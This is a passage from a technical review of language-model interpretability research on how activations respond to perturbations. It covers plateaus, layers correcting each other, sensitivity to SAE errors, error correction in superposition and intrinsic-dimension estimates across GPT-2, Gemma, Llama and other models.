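The plateaus also appear without LayerNorm. In a version of GPT-2 Large that replaces LayerNorm with a linear operation, the curves were almost identical to the original model's. But that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, and further training removed its LayerNorm, so its MLPs may have learned their behaviour while LayerNorm was still present. In the ordinary model, activations become shorter near the border, so the same small change has a larger effect there after LayerNorm. LayerNorm may therefore help to sharpen borders in models that have it.

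The MLPs' Jacobians fit this explanation. The experimenters measured each MLP's overall sensitivity at every step from A to B, using the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian. The norm was low on the plateaus and peaked at the border, where the activation also moved furthest per step. The peak was narrower in later layers, partly because earlier layers had already moved most of the steps towards A or B, leaving few near the border. The number of MLP units that switched on or off per unit of distance also rose moderately at the border.

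A low norm on the plateau means that the MLP responds weakly to a typical random push, which is needed to explain the results for GPT-2 small. Finlayson and colleagues also report that feedforward layers do most of the correcting in their study of basins in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models from 2024 and later.

### Layers that undo part of each other's work

Freezing the MLPs shows that they are necessary for plateaus, but it doesn't show what they write into the residual stream. An MLP might not react to a push, which would then shrink only relative to the growing stream, or it might write something that cancels the push.

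Layers cancel part of one another's output even without any perturbation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) measured the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and compared neighbouring layers' vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other.

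If both vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first wrote. Chance can't explain this, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. The MLPs appear to cause most of it, because their outputs oppose both the previous MLP's output and the attention output just before them, while attention outputs tend to reinforce one another.

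To test whether the second layer reacts to the first, which negative similarity alone doesn't show, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the first layer's output before the second layer read it. Doubling the output made the second layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition, almost in proportion. When they removed the output, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, partly replacing it. The capacity for correction began to decline once the output exceeded twice its normal size. If the correction of other disturbances declines in a similar way, that would help explain why a plateau ends, since more and more of the push would remain uncorrected.

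Patrawala and colleagues also used the Jacobian to find which directions a layer corrects. If the layer responds to a push δ along some direction by adding λδ, the residual stream then holds δ + λδ. A λ of −1 cancels the push completely, and a λ of 0.5 enlarges it by half. In Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the Jacobian with its transpose and computed the eigenvalues, which play the role of λ. About 3,000 of the 4,096 were negative. In the directions that carried most of the previous layer's output, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5, which means the layer deletes some parts of that output and strengthens others.

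We can't infer from this result how much of a random push a layer cancels. For an isotropic push, the average change along the push's own direction depends on the mean of the eigenvalues, and a few large positive eigenvalues could outweigh thousands of slightly negative ones.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer activates several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might activate features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would then remove the first two. They haven't tested this idea directly. If it is right, the correction developed to filter the model's own candidate features, and any protection against random pushes is a side effect.

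The correction can't be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus but no systematic opposition between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this opposition in Microsoft's Phi models either, although Janiak and colleagues report that both GPT and Phi have stable regions similar to those in OLMo and Qwen2. In the other model families, the correction may add to whatever produces plateaus in GPT-2. Plateaus and the opposition both develop during training. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent after 5 per cent of pretraining and had appeared in the middle layers by 21 per cent.

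When researchers disable one component of a model, such as an attention layer, later components can make up for part of the loss. This has been called self-repair since 2023. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2025) describes a final stage of processing that suppresses irrelevant features, and reports that models were resilient to having two neighbouring layers swapped. Self-repair concerns the loss of a component, whereas a random push adds something the model has never had to process. Models may handle both through the same mechanism, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

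### Does the push disappear?

If later layers cancel a push, the disturbed activation should move back towards the undisturbed one. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, added isotropic Gaussian noise with a relative size of 0.1 to 0.5 to the residual stream at the first layer of models from six families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The noise reduced the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed runs in early layers, but the similarity generally recovered in later layers. It recovered less for passages the models had memorised, so tolerance to noise depends on the text as well as the model.

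Cosine similarity can recover in later layers even if the model doesn't correct the perturbation. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a perpendicular push has length 5. The original and pushed activations are 27 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. If later layers add the same vector of length 40 to both, at right angles to the activation and the push, the angle falls to 7 degrees and the similarity rises to 0.99, although the difference between them still has length 5. Because activations usually grow with depth, some recovery would occur even if the push had no effect on what later layers add.

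Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They added a vector for a concept such as origami to the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activation from the disturbed one and measured how much of the difference still pointed along the added vector. This amount decayed roughly exponentially, so the later layers did gradually remove the part of the disturbance that lay along its original direction. A random vector might fade at a different rate than a concept vector, though.

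A push that fades in its original direction can still leave traces elsewhere. When Hahami and colleagues added the vector to one of ten sentences, the model could identify the sentence in up to 88 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent by chance. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found something similar for random noise. Eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters could identify which of two sentences had noise in its activations, most of them with perfect accuracy at some noise level. They could do this at noise levels low enough that they could still answer simple questions about the sentences. A plateau therefore keeps the push from having much effect on the prediction the model would otherwise make, but it doesn't erase all information about the push.

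*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) seems to contradict the role of MLPs as correctors. It computes Jacobians for the separate parts of a transformer and concludes that attention and MLPs expand small disturbances, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the expansion. But a correction can look like a strong response if we consider the MLP alone. If an MLP responds to a push δ with −δ, its output changes by as much as its input did, and the push disappears only when the residual connection adds the two. To tell whether the block corrects or amplifies a push, we therefore have to add the original push to the response given by the MLP's Jacobian.

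Jaca and colleagues also follow the model over many generated tokens and find that small disturbances lead to sudden divergence. This is compatible with plateaus. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the most likely token the same, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, so a long answer can change even if the disturbance barely affects a single prediction.

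### Where damage begins in newer models

Small random pushes have little effect, but the damage rises steeply past a threshold. This contradicts the strictest form of the narrow-manifold claim, but it doesn't show that the set of natural activations is wide, because a thin set surrounded by a region where pushes do little damage would give the same result.

The plateaus also exist in newer models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim find them in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. In Gemma, the median response to ten isotropic directions over 30 short prompts stayed close to zero for small rotations. Janiak and colleagues had described similar regions in other model families, and Gemma was the only exception they mentioned. That exception may have come from the method, since the two studies used different paths and measures, or from the version of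 Gemma.

The plateau-breaking angles that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report can't be compared directly with the 40 degrees in GPT-2 small. They test directions in pairs and set the threshold at half the largest response along the less responsive direction. Their angles therefore mark where the response has already risen well above the plateau, whereas 40 degrees is roughly where it starts to rise.

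Fornasiere and colleagues tested behaviour by showing eight models two sentences, disturbing the activations for one sentence, and asking a simple question, such as which sentence was about animals. They disturbed every attention and MLP output in every layer, for all tokens of that sentence. All eight models answered perfectly until the disturbance exceeded a threshold, after which accuracy fell.

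The largest standard deviation of Gaussian noise at which accuracy stayed at 95 per cent or more ranged from 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B to 0.27 in Seed-OSS-36B. These values are absolute and the models' internal vectors differ in length, so Seed isn't necessarily almost 70 times as robust as Mistral.

Their experiments with dropout allow a fairer comparison. Dropout sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p, which keeps the average unchanged. An entry v then varies around its original value with variance v² · p/(1 − p). Summed over all entries, this gives a disturbance with a typical relative size of

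√(p / (1 − p)).

At p = 0.5, the disturbance is as long as the vector. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, the least tolerant of the eight models, kept their accuracy up to p = 0.46, where the disturbance is 0.92 times as long as the vector. Seed-OSS-36B kept its accuracy up to p = 0.86, where the disturbance is about 2.5 times as long. These ratios are for individual attention and MLP outputs, not the whole residual stream.

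However, the questions were easy. A model can recognise that a sentence is about dogs even after losing most of the detail, and independent noise on about 15 tokens partly averages out. In half of the trials, the correct answer was the undisturbed sentence. The weaker recovery of memorised passages suggests that the same disturbance could do more harm to a calculation or an exact quotation.

The evidence is much broader for the existence of plateaus than for their cause:

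| Finding | Evidence from GPT-2 | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Small pushes have little effect | GPT-2 small | Six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
| Natural activations have sharp borders between them | GPT-2 small and Large | OLMo and Qwen2 models up to 7 billion parameters, in Janiak and colleagues |
| Natural activations tolerate a random push better than Gaussian ones | GPT-2 small | Finlayson and colleagues compare the two with other measures |
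| Freezing the MLPs removes the plateaus | GPT-2 Large | Finlayson and colleagues also observe that MLPs do most of the correcting |
| Plateaus survive without LayerNorm | A retrained GPT-2 Large | None |
| Neighbouring layers oppose each other | Absent | Five families, in Patrawala and colleagues |

The freezing experiment would be the most useful one to repeat, because running it in Llama or Qwen2 could show whether the opposition between neighbouring layers contributes to the plateaus or merely occurs in the same models.

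## Why do some directions change the output more than random ones?

GPT-2 small tolerates large random perturbations to its activations, but perturbations of the same size in other directions can change its output much more. In a 2024 experiment, Wes Gurnee replaced activations with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Depending on the layer, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random points at the same distance from the original activations.

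An SAE leaves out part of every activation, and its users hope that this part is unimportant noise. Gurnee's result suggested that SAE errors lie in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. Several simple explanations for the gap between SAE errors and random ones failed. SAEs tend to return vectors that are too short, but the change in length didn't account for the gap. Errors accumulating over many tokens didn't explain it either, because it remained when Gurnee altered only one token. The gap was also unrelated to how rare a token was. At individual tokens, some reconstructions did no more damage than a typical random push, while others did far more than the average of 500 random pushes.

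### What counts as a random direction?

Gurnee chose random points in isotropic directions. Natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which alone can make an isotropic push look harmless. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, 10 of them carry 90 per cent of the variance, and only those 10 affect later layers. An isotropic push has on average 10 per cent of its squared length in those 10 dimensions, while a push that follows the covariance of natural activations has about 90 per cent there. Since the KL divergence from a small push grows with its squared length in those dimensions, the covariance-matched push causes about nine times as much divergence as an isotropic push of the same length.

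Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested how much of the puzzle came from this choice. They added αd to the original activation x_base, where d is a vector of length 1 and α is the length of the push. Their main experiments used layer 6 of GPT-2 small and about 2 million tokens of web text. They compared these directions:

| Direction | Formula, before scaling to length 1 |
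|---|---|
| Isotropic random | u, with every direction equally likely |
| Towards a Gaussian point | x_cov − x_base |
| Between two Gaussian points | x_cov,1 − x_cov,2 |
| Towards another natural activation | x_real − x_base |
| Between two other natural activations | x_real,1 − x_real,2 |
| SAE error | SAE(x_base) − x_base |
| SAE feature | one column of W_dec |

Here x_real is the activation from an unrelated text, and x_cov is a random vector from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural activations. Subtracting one such Gaussian vector from another cancels their mean and doubles their covariance. Scaling removes the factor of two, so x_cov,1 − x_cov,2 gives a covariance-matched direction that doesn't depend on the original activation.

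Covariance-matched pushes changed the output more than isotropic ones, and their effect was much closer to that of the SAE errors. At layer 6, replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the KL divergence by nearly the same amount as a covariance-matched push of equal length. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why. Most of the gap Gurnee found between SAE errors and random pushes therefore came from a comparison with directions that have little effect on GPT-2's output, but some of it may be real.

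### Pushes that also remove the original

The formulas in the table show a problem with an earlier experiment. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2's output changes sooner when they push an activation towards another natural activation than when they push it towards a Gaussian point. They took this as evidence that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions, since the difference between two natural activations should consist of features. But both directions contain −x_base, so both pushes also erase the activation they start from.

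For example, if three activations have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, moving the first halfway towards the second is a push of length 0.71. This halves every feature of the first activation and turns it by 45 degrees, so after normalisation its original component has 71 per cent of its former size. A push of the same length along the difference between the second and third activations leaves the original component intact and turns the first activation by only 35 degrees. Normalisation then reduces the original component to 82 per cent of its former size.

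Lee and Heimersheim found that perturbations containing −x_base changed the output more on average, whether the target was natural or Gaussian. When they used differences between two other points, natural and Gaussian directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the 2024 report saying these baseline effects might largely explain the earlier result.

Rotations complicate this explanation. In a norm-matched rotation, only the part of the direction perpendicular to the activation matters, so including −x_base makes no difference. Yet Heimersheim and Mendel had seen the same gap with rotations. Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight-line perturbations, mostly at layer 6 and on all tokens at once, whereas the earlier experiments perturbed the last token at an early layer. The original result is doubtful, but the new baseline doesn't fully explain it.

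### Are SAE directions special?

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed along single SAE features that were absent from the text. These pushes always changed the output more than isotropic ones. Whether they also changed it more than covariance-matched ones depended on the SAE, and SAEs that used fewer features per activation had directions with stronger effects. Sparser SAEs might find directions that the model uses, but Lee points out in a forum post on the same experiments that the sparser SAEs' directions may simply lie closer to those in which activations vary most.

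Some SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim expected these "end-to-end" SAEs to find the most influential directions, but their features had no more effect than those of ordinary SAEs. The end-to-end SAEs' reconstructions lie far from the original activation but barely change the output. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched the error vector, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. The average distance between two natural activations at that layer is about 82, so an end-to-end SAE can make errors more than half that long with little effect on the output. Lee suspects that it does so by using directions in which natural activations hardly vary.

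SAE errors have structure even where they do the same damage as covariance-matched noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used linear regression to predict the error vector from the original activation, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the regression explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, so an SAE repeatedly misses some of the same directions. The unpredicted part of the error also hurt the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size. An average KL divergence can't reveal this structure, because very different errors can produce the same average.

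### How a model could absorb scattered noise

The choice of baseline explains why isotropic perturbations have little effect, but not why the output stays nearly flat as a perturbation grows and then changes steeply. One theory attributes the flat stretch to superposition. A model that computes with overlapping features has to remove the interference between them, and the same mechanism would remove small random perturbations.

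The size of the false readings has a lower limit. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give it for F features in d dimensions, when the model reads each feature by an inner product:

W = (F − d) / (d · (F − 1)).

A feature active at strength 1 can cause a false reading in another feature. W is the lowest average of the squared false readings that any arrangement of directions, trained or not, can reach. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, W is about 0.00023, and its square root, the typical false reading, is 0.015. Random directions give an average within 0.05 per cent of W, while the averages for 40 published sets of learned directions, 24 of them from SAEs, are 0.6 to 20 per cent above it.

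With 25 active features, the false readings add up like random noise to about 0.015 · √25 = 0.077, which is easy to distinguish from a true reading of 1. The errors become a problem when the next layer computes something from these readings and passes the errors on. If each layer doubled an initial error of 0.05, it would reach 0.4 after three layers, and it would no longer be clear whether a feature is present. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects this problem in an earlier mathematical design for packing many small networks into one, where errors grew too large over several layers.

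Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed networks that avoid this growth. Their features are either present (1) or absent (0), and a readout has interference ε if every reading lies within ε of the correct value. They alternate layers that compute logical combinations of features, such as "A and B", with layers that only clean up errors. The cleaning layers use the function

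round(x) = 3 · [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)],

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Anything below 1/3 becomes 0, anything above 2/3 becomes 1, and values in between rise in a straight line. A false reading of 0.077 disappears, and a genuine reading that interference has reduced to 0.92 becomes 1 again.

A network with fewer neurons than features can't give each feature its own rounding unit, so Hänni and colleagues connect every feature to a random group of neurons, with random positive and negative signs. Each neuron adds up its inputs and rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, provided the error is less than 1/3. The network then recovers a feature by averaging over its group. Rounding fails at a neuron connected to too many active features, but most of each group is unaffected as long as few features are active at once. With these rounding layers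 between its computing layers, a network of width d can carry out computations on roughly d^1.5 features over many layers, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The theory predicts that the effect of a push depends on its direction as well as its length. In the example with 25 active features of strength 1, the activation is about 5 long. An isotropic push of length 1 changes a typical reading by about 0.016, which raises the noise from 0.077 to only 0.078, and rounding removes nearly all of this noise. A push of length 1 along an absent feature, however, raises that feature's reading from about 0 to about 1, so later layers respond as if the feature were fully present.

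The theory's prediction is less clear for a push towards another natural activation. Heimersheim and Mendel assumed that an activation contains about 100 features out of some 20,000, so the difference between two activations changes about 200 readings. If the changes are equal and the features nearly perpendicular, each reading changes by 7 per cent of the push's length. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, an isotropic random push changes a typical reading by only 3.6 per cent of its length, but the largest of the 20,000 changes is about 14 per cent. The random push should therefore cross a threshold first, unless a few strong features dominate the difference between the two activations. Pushes along single feature directions therefore test the theory much better.

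Hänni and colleagues prove that networks with error correction can compute in superposition, but they don't prove that trained language models work this way. Their proofs cover very large networks with sparse, binary features and no residual stream. They describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as only weak evidence for the theory.

### Would any accurate model show the same thing?

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, Lawrence Chan, one of Hänni's co-authors, argued that superposition isn't needed to explain the findings. Suppose a model reads five worked examples and then answers an exam question. Swapping the examples for five others changes the activations slightly but not the correct answer. A model that usually answers correctly must therefore be insensitive to many small changes around natural activations. Training doesn't push it to be equally consistent around vectors that no text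 produces.

Chan's explanation was that if the model reads information along particular directions, a push along one of them changes that reading a lot, while a random push barely changes any of the readings. This holds whether or not the model has more features than dimensions.

Heimersheim accepted that the experiments couldn't distinguish a model with superposition from one without it, but replied that correct behaviour still needed explaining and that the layers had to absorb the push somehow. In a quick test, Heimersheim pushed at the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between natural and random directions disappeared. The difference therefore didn't arise when the model converted its final activation into probabilities. Heimersheim thought some form of error correction was still needed, though perhaps not the one that superposition requires.

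Chan's objection is hard to test by pushing along one direction at a time, because correct behaviour and error correction predict much the same curves. Combining two directions gives a more specific test. A push of length 0.45 along one absent feature gives a reading of 0.45, and part of it survives the rounding function. A push of the same length halfway between two perpendicular features gives a reading of only 0.32 for each, and the function removes both. If a model corrects errors feature by feature, a push along a mixture of two features should therefore change its output less than an equally long push along either one.

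### Measuring the response to mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran this test in June 2026. Their main candidates for feature directions were contrastive directions. To build each one, they took at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in a single concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's in each pair and averaged the differences. They built 33 of these directions: 14 for concepts such as wealth, tense and sentiment, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages.

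For each pair of directions, they removed the parts that point along the starting activation a and made the two remaining vectors perpendicular. They then mixed the resulting unit vectors d₁ and d₂ and rotated the activation towards the mixture by an angle α, without changing its length. The mixture is

d(φ) = cos(φ) · d₁ + sin(φ) · d₂.

The angle φ sets the proportions of the mixture. The mixture is all d₁ at 0 degrees, equal parts d₁ and d₂ at 45 degrees, and all d₂ at 90 degrees. Making two directions perpendicular can distort them if they overlap, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept only the 318 pairs of contrastive directions with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

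For every mixture, they measured the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest α at which the change in a late layer passes the threshold for that pair of directions. They had first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 when measured with KL divergence, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once.

They described the response to a push v by the formula

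R(v) = F(w₁ · |f₁ · v|^p + w₂ · |f₂ · v|^p + …).

Each f is a direction to which the model may respond, w is its weight, F turns the sum into a response, and p is the exponent they wanted to know. If only d₁ and d₂ contribute, with plateau-breaking angles α₁ and α₂, a mixture breaks the plateau when

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

With suitable axes, the solutions form an ellipse when p is 2. For larger p, the curve is a superellipse, which bulges towards the corners of a rectangle. Because the formula divides by sin α₁ and sin α₂, the exponent isn't affected if the model is more sensitive to one direction than to the other. It depends only on how mixtures compare with the pure directions.

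Suppose each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. An even mixture of the two also breaks it at 30 degrees if p is 2, but at 34 degrees if p is 3. As p grows without limit, the angle approaches 45 degrees, because in the limit the model responds only when one of the two components crosses its own threshold.

### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

With an exponent of 2, the sum in the response formula is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, where A is a d × d matrix. Such a form can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions. For example, if three equally weighted feature directions lie in a plane, 60 degrees apart, the three squared projections of a push of length 1 add up to 1.5 at any angle. The model would then respond no more strongly along the features than in any other direction in the plane.

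Even with unequal weights, a quadratic form can't have 100,000 separate peaks in 4,096 dimensions. In d dimensions, it has at most d perpendicular axes with non-zero eigenvalues, and the response peaks along only one of them unless several share the largest eigenvalue. Even two perpendicular features can't both produce a larger response than their mixtures. If their weights are 4 and 1, an even mixture has a response of 2.5, which is between the responses to the two features alone.

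When the exponent p is above 2, a push has more effect if it is concentrated on fewer features. If a push of length 1 spreads evenly over n perpendicular features, each projection is 1/√n, and the sum in the formula is n^(1 − p/2). For p = 2 this is 1 for any n. For p = 3 and n = 100 it is only 0.1, so the push has much less effect than one of the same length along a single feature, where the sum is 1.

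The exponent is also connected to the smooth response discussed earlier. For very small pushes, the KL divergence and the squared change in a later layer are both quadratic, so the elongated-cloud account predicts an exponent of about 2 in that range. At the half-maximum threshold, higher-order effects could shift the exponent even in a model without error correction, and the controls are meant to show whether they do.

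### What the exponents were

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared contrastive directions with two other sets of candidates. One set was the 33 features of a Gemma-2-9B SAE most active on a sample of web text. The other came from MELBO, a method that Mack and Turner introduced in 2024. MELBO searches, without labelled prompts, for a direction that changes a later layer as much as possible. The directions it finds often steer the model in ways that people can interpret.

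The controls included isotropic random directions, principal components (the perpendicular directions in which natural activations vary most), and random-difference directions. The random-difference directions were built like contrastive directions but from pairs of unrelated texts, so they had the covariance of natural activations without a shared concept. The table shows the mean exponents in Gemma-2-9B. Its last column, calculated from the formula, shows the extra push, measured by sin α, that an even mixture needs at the mean exponent if both pure directions are equally sensitive.

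| Direction | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE feature | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The contrastive result is the best supported. It held in all six models in which the researchers had found plateaus. It also held when they added vectors instead of rotating activations, perturbed activations at layers 5, 10 or 20, used KL divergence, halved or doubled the threshold, or took the starting activations from Chinese Wikipedia or computer code. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

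The evidence for the other candidates is weaker. MELBO's interval almost reaches 2. MELBO also looks for directions with unusually strong effects, so mixtures of those directions may well have weaker effects whatever the reason for the peaks. The SAE result comes from one SAE in one model.

A direction can also have an exponent above 2 without being especially sensitive, because the exponent only compares it with its mixtures. In preliminary experiments from March 2026, SAE directions in Gemma-2-9B needed about the same rotation as random ones to produce a response, while the contrastive direction from English to Mandarin needed much less.

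The isotropic and random-difference controls are weaker tests than they look. A mixture of two independent isotropic directions is also an isotropic direction, so the output can't change more, on average, along the pure directions than along the mixtures. The exponent must therefore be close to 2 for any model. Averaging 30 differences makes the random-difference directions nearly Gaussian, so nearly the same argument applies to them. These two controls do show that the fitting method doesn't raise the exponent by itself. The principal components are a stronger control because a mixture of two of them isn't another principal component.

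The effect is also small. At an exponent of 2.42, if two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 30 degrees, an even mix of them breaks it at about 32 degrees. If the formula also held for 100 perpendicular features, a push spread evenly over all of them would have to be about 1.5 times as long as a push along one feature to break the plateau, compared with 10 times as long under separate hard thresholds. The measurements therefore fit a model that suppresses scattered pushes somewhat more than concentrated ones, but not the sharp rounding in Hänni and colleagues' construction, unless contrastive directions miss the true features by a wide margin.

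### A check with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a small network with known features to find out how much such a miss matters. Its design comes from Vaintrob's *A Tale of Three Theories* (2026). The input has one coordinate per feature, with two features present and random noise on all coordinates, and the network has to remove the noise. It has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, so features that are separate in the input overlap inside the network.

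The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, and it was highest in the network with the most features. In one network with 8,192 features, perturbations along two features broke the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 to 4.3, those along an even mixture at 4.70, and those along random directions at 5.93. Turning the directions away from the true features lowered the exponent towards 2, and it was already between 2.3 and 2.6 at a cosine similarity of 0.8.

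Approximate contrastive directions could therefore give an exponent of about 2.4 even if a language model's true features had exponents above 3. But the small network suppresses weak signals by design. Its neurons apply tanh³, which turns 0.1 into about 0.001, and the researchers drew its weights at random and tuned only their scale and sparsity. The check shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists, but not how strong the correction is in Gemma or Llama. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't rely much on the exact values.

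### Other explanations for a high exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that their results would also fit a model without feature-specific thresholds, in which later layers move activations that are slightly off a manifold of natural activations back to it. Contrastive directions lead from one kind of natural text to another, so an activation pushed along them may stay close to the manifold. A mixture of these directions could leave the manifold where it curves or branches. The layers would then cancel part of the push, which would also produce an exponent above 2.

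Consistent with this alternative, Finlayson and colleagues find separate basins along directions that correspond to a meaning, with steering moving activations from one basin to another. A special response to feature directions is therefore compatible with either basins or the suppression of small readings.

Comparing common and rare pairs of features could help distinguish the two explanations. Many texts describe a poor woman, and in one demonstration, pushing Gemma towards both poverty and femininity produced a story about a homeless woman. Far fewer short texts combine Python and Lisp. If later layers return activations to the natural set, the exponent should be higher for Python and Lisp, because their mixture is further from the model's usual inputs. If the layers suppress small readings one feature at a time, the exponent shouldn't depend on whether the two features normally occur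 together.

An exponent above 2 doesn't identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched directly for the directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that a high exponent is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. The claim that it is necessary assumes that the model corrects errors feature by feature.

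## How thin is the set of natural activations?

The manifold explanation for the weaker response to mixtures works only if natural activations form a thin set. Researchers usually estimate that the set has about 10 to 30 dimensions, in activation spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. However, their methods can't easily distinguish a thin manifold from a long, narrow cloud, and several results suggest that the set isn't one smooth piece.

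### Estimating dimension from distances

The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of independent directions in which its points vary locally. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. The distances between neighbours can therefore be used to estimate the dimension, even if the set is curved.

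The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN), which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates the dimension d of a set of activations from only two distances per activation, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to the next one. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability x^(−d). This follows because the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, and a ball of radius r₂/x has x^(−d) of the volume. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, a quarter on a surface, and about one in a million in 20 dimensions.

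The average of ln μ is 1/d, so the estimate from N activations is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

Suppose three activations have ratios of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.10. Their natural logarithms add up to 0.164, so the estimate is 3/0.164, or about 18. Real measurements use thousands of activations. In a test with a known answer, *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) used a random network to turn 4 numbers into vectors with 512 entries, and TwoNN's estimate agreed with the true dimension of 4.

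At such short distances, noise typically makes the TwoNN estimate too high, much as an ink line that looks one-dimensional from afar has width under a microscope. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) note this problem in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, and kept only a quarter of their data to move neighbours further apart. A later method, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. Researchers usually try several neighbourhood sizes and choose one at which the estimate levels off.

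### Why principal components give a larger number

An older approach is to count how many principal components account for, say, 99 per cent of the variance. This gives the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds nearly all of the set. For a curved set, this number is larger than the intrinsic dimension. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single angle specifies any point on it, but it has two principal components, each with half of the variance.

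The gap can be much larger. Consider the curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, … , cos 50t, sin 50t),

where t runs once from 0 to 360 degrees. A single number, t, specifies any point on it. But all 100 coordinates have the same variance and none is correlated with another, so 99 per cent of the variance takes 99 components. Both counts are correct. We need one number to say where we are on the curve, but a linear layer needs 100 dimensions to carry the whole curve without distortion.

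The two approaches can still agree about which layers have the most complex activations. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) examined the outputs that MLPs add to the residual stream and found that the middle layers needed the most components in all six models tested. Nearest-neighbour estimates also usually peak before the last layers.

### Measured dimensions by layer and model

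Valeriani and colleagues measured the dimension at every layer of transformers trained on proteins and images. In the protein models it rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers, and rose again at the end. The image models peaked at 25 to 32 and then fell to about 22. Larger models had higher peaks. Their preliminary results for the language model Llama 2 70B were less regular, with three peaks.

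Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per activation. They took the last token's activation from 20-token excerpts of books, Wikipedia and a mixed corpus. The estimates were on the order of 10. In four of the models, the main peak in estimated dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

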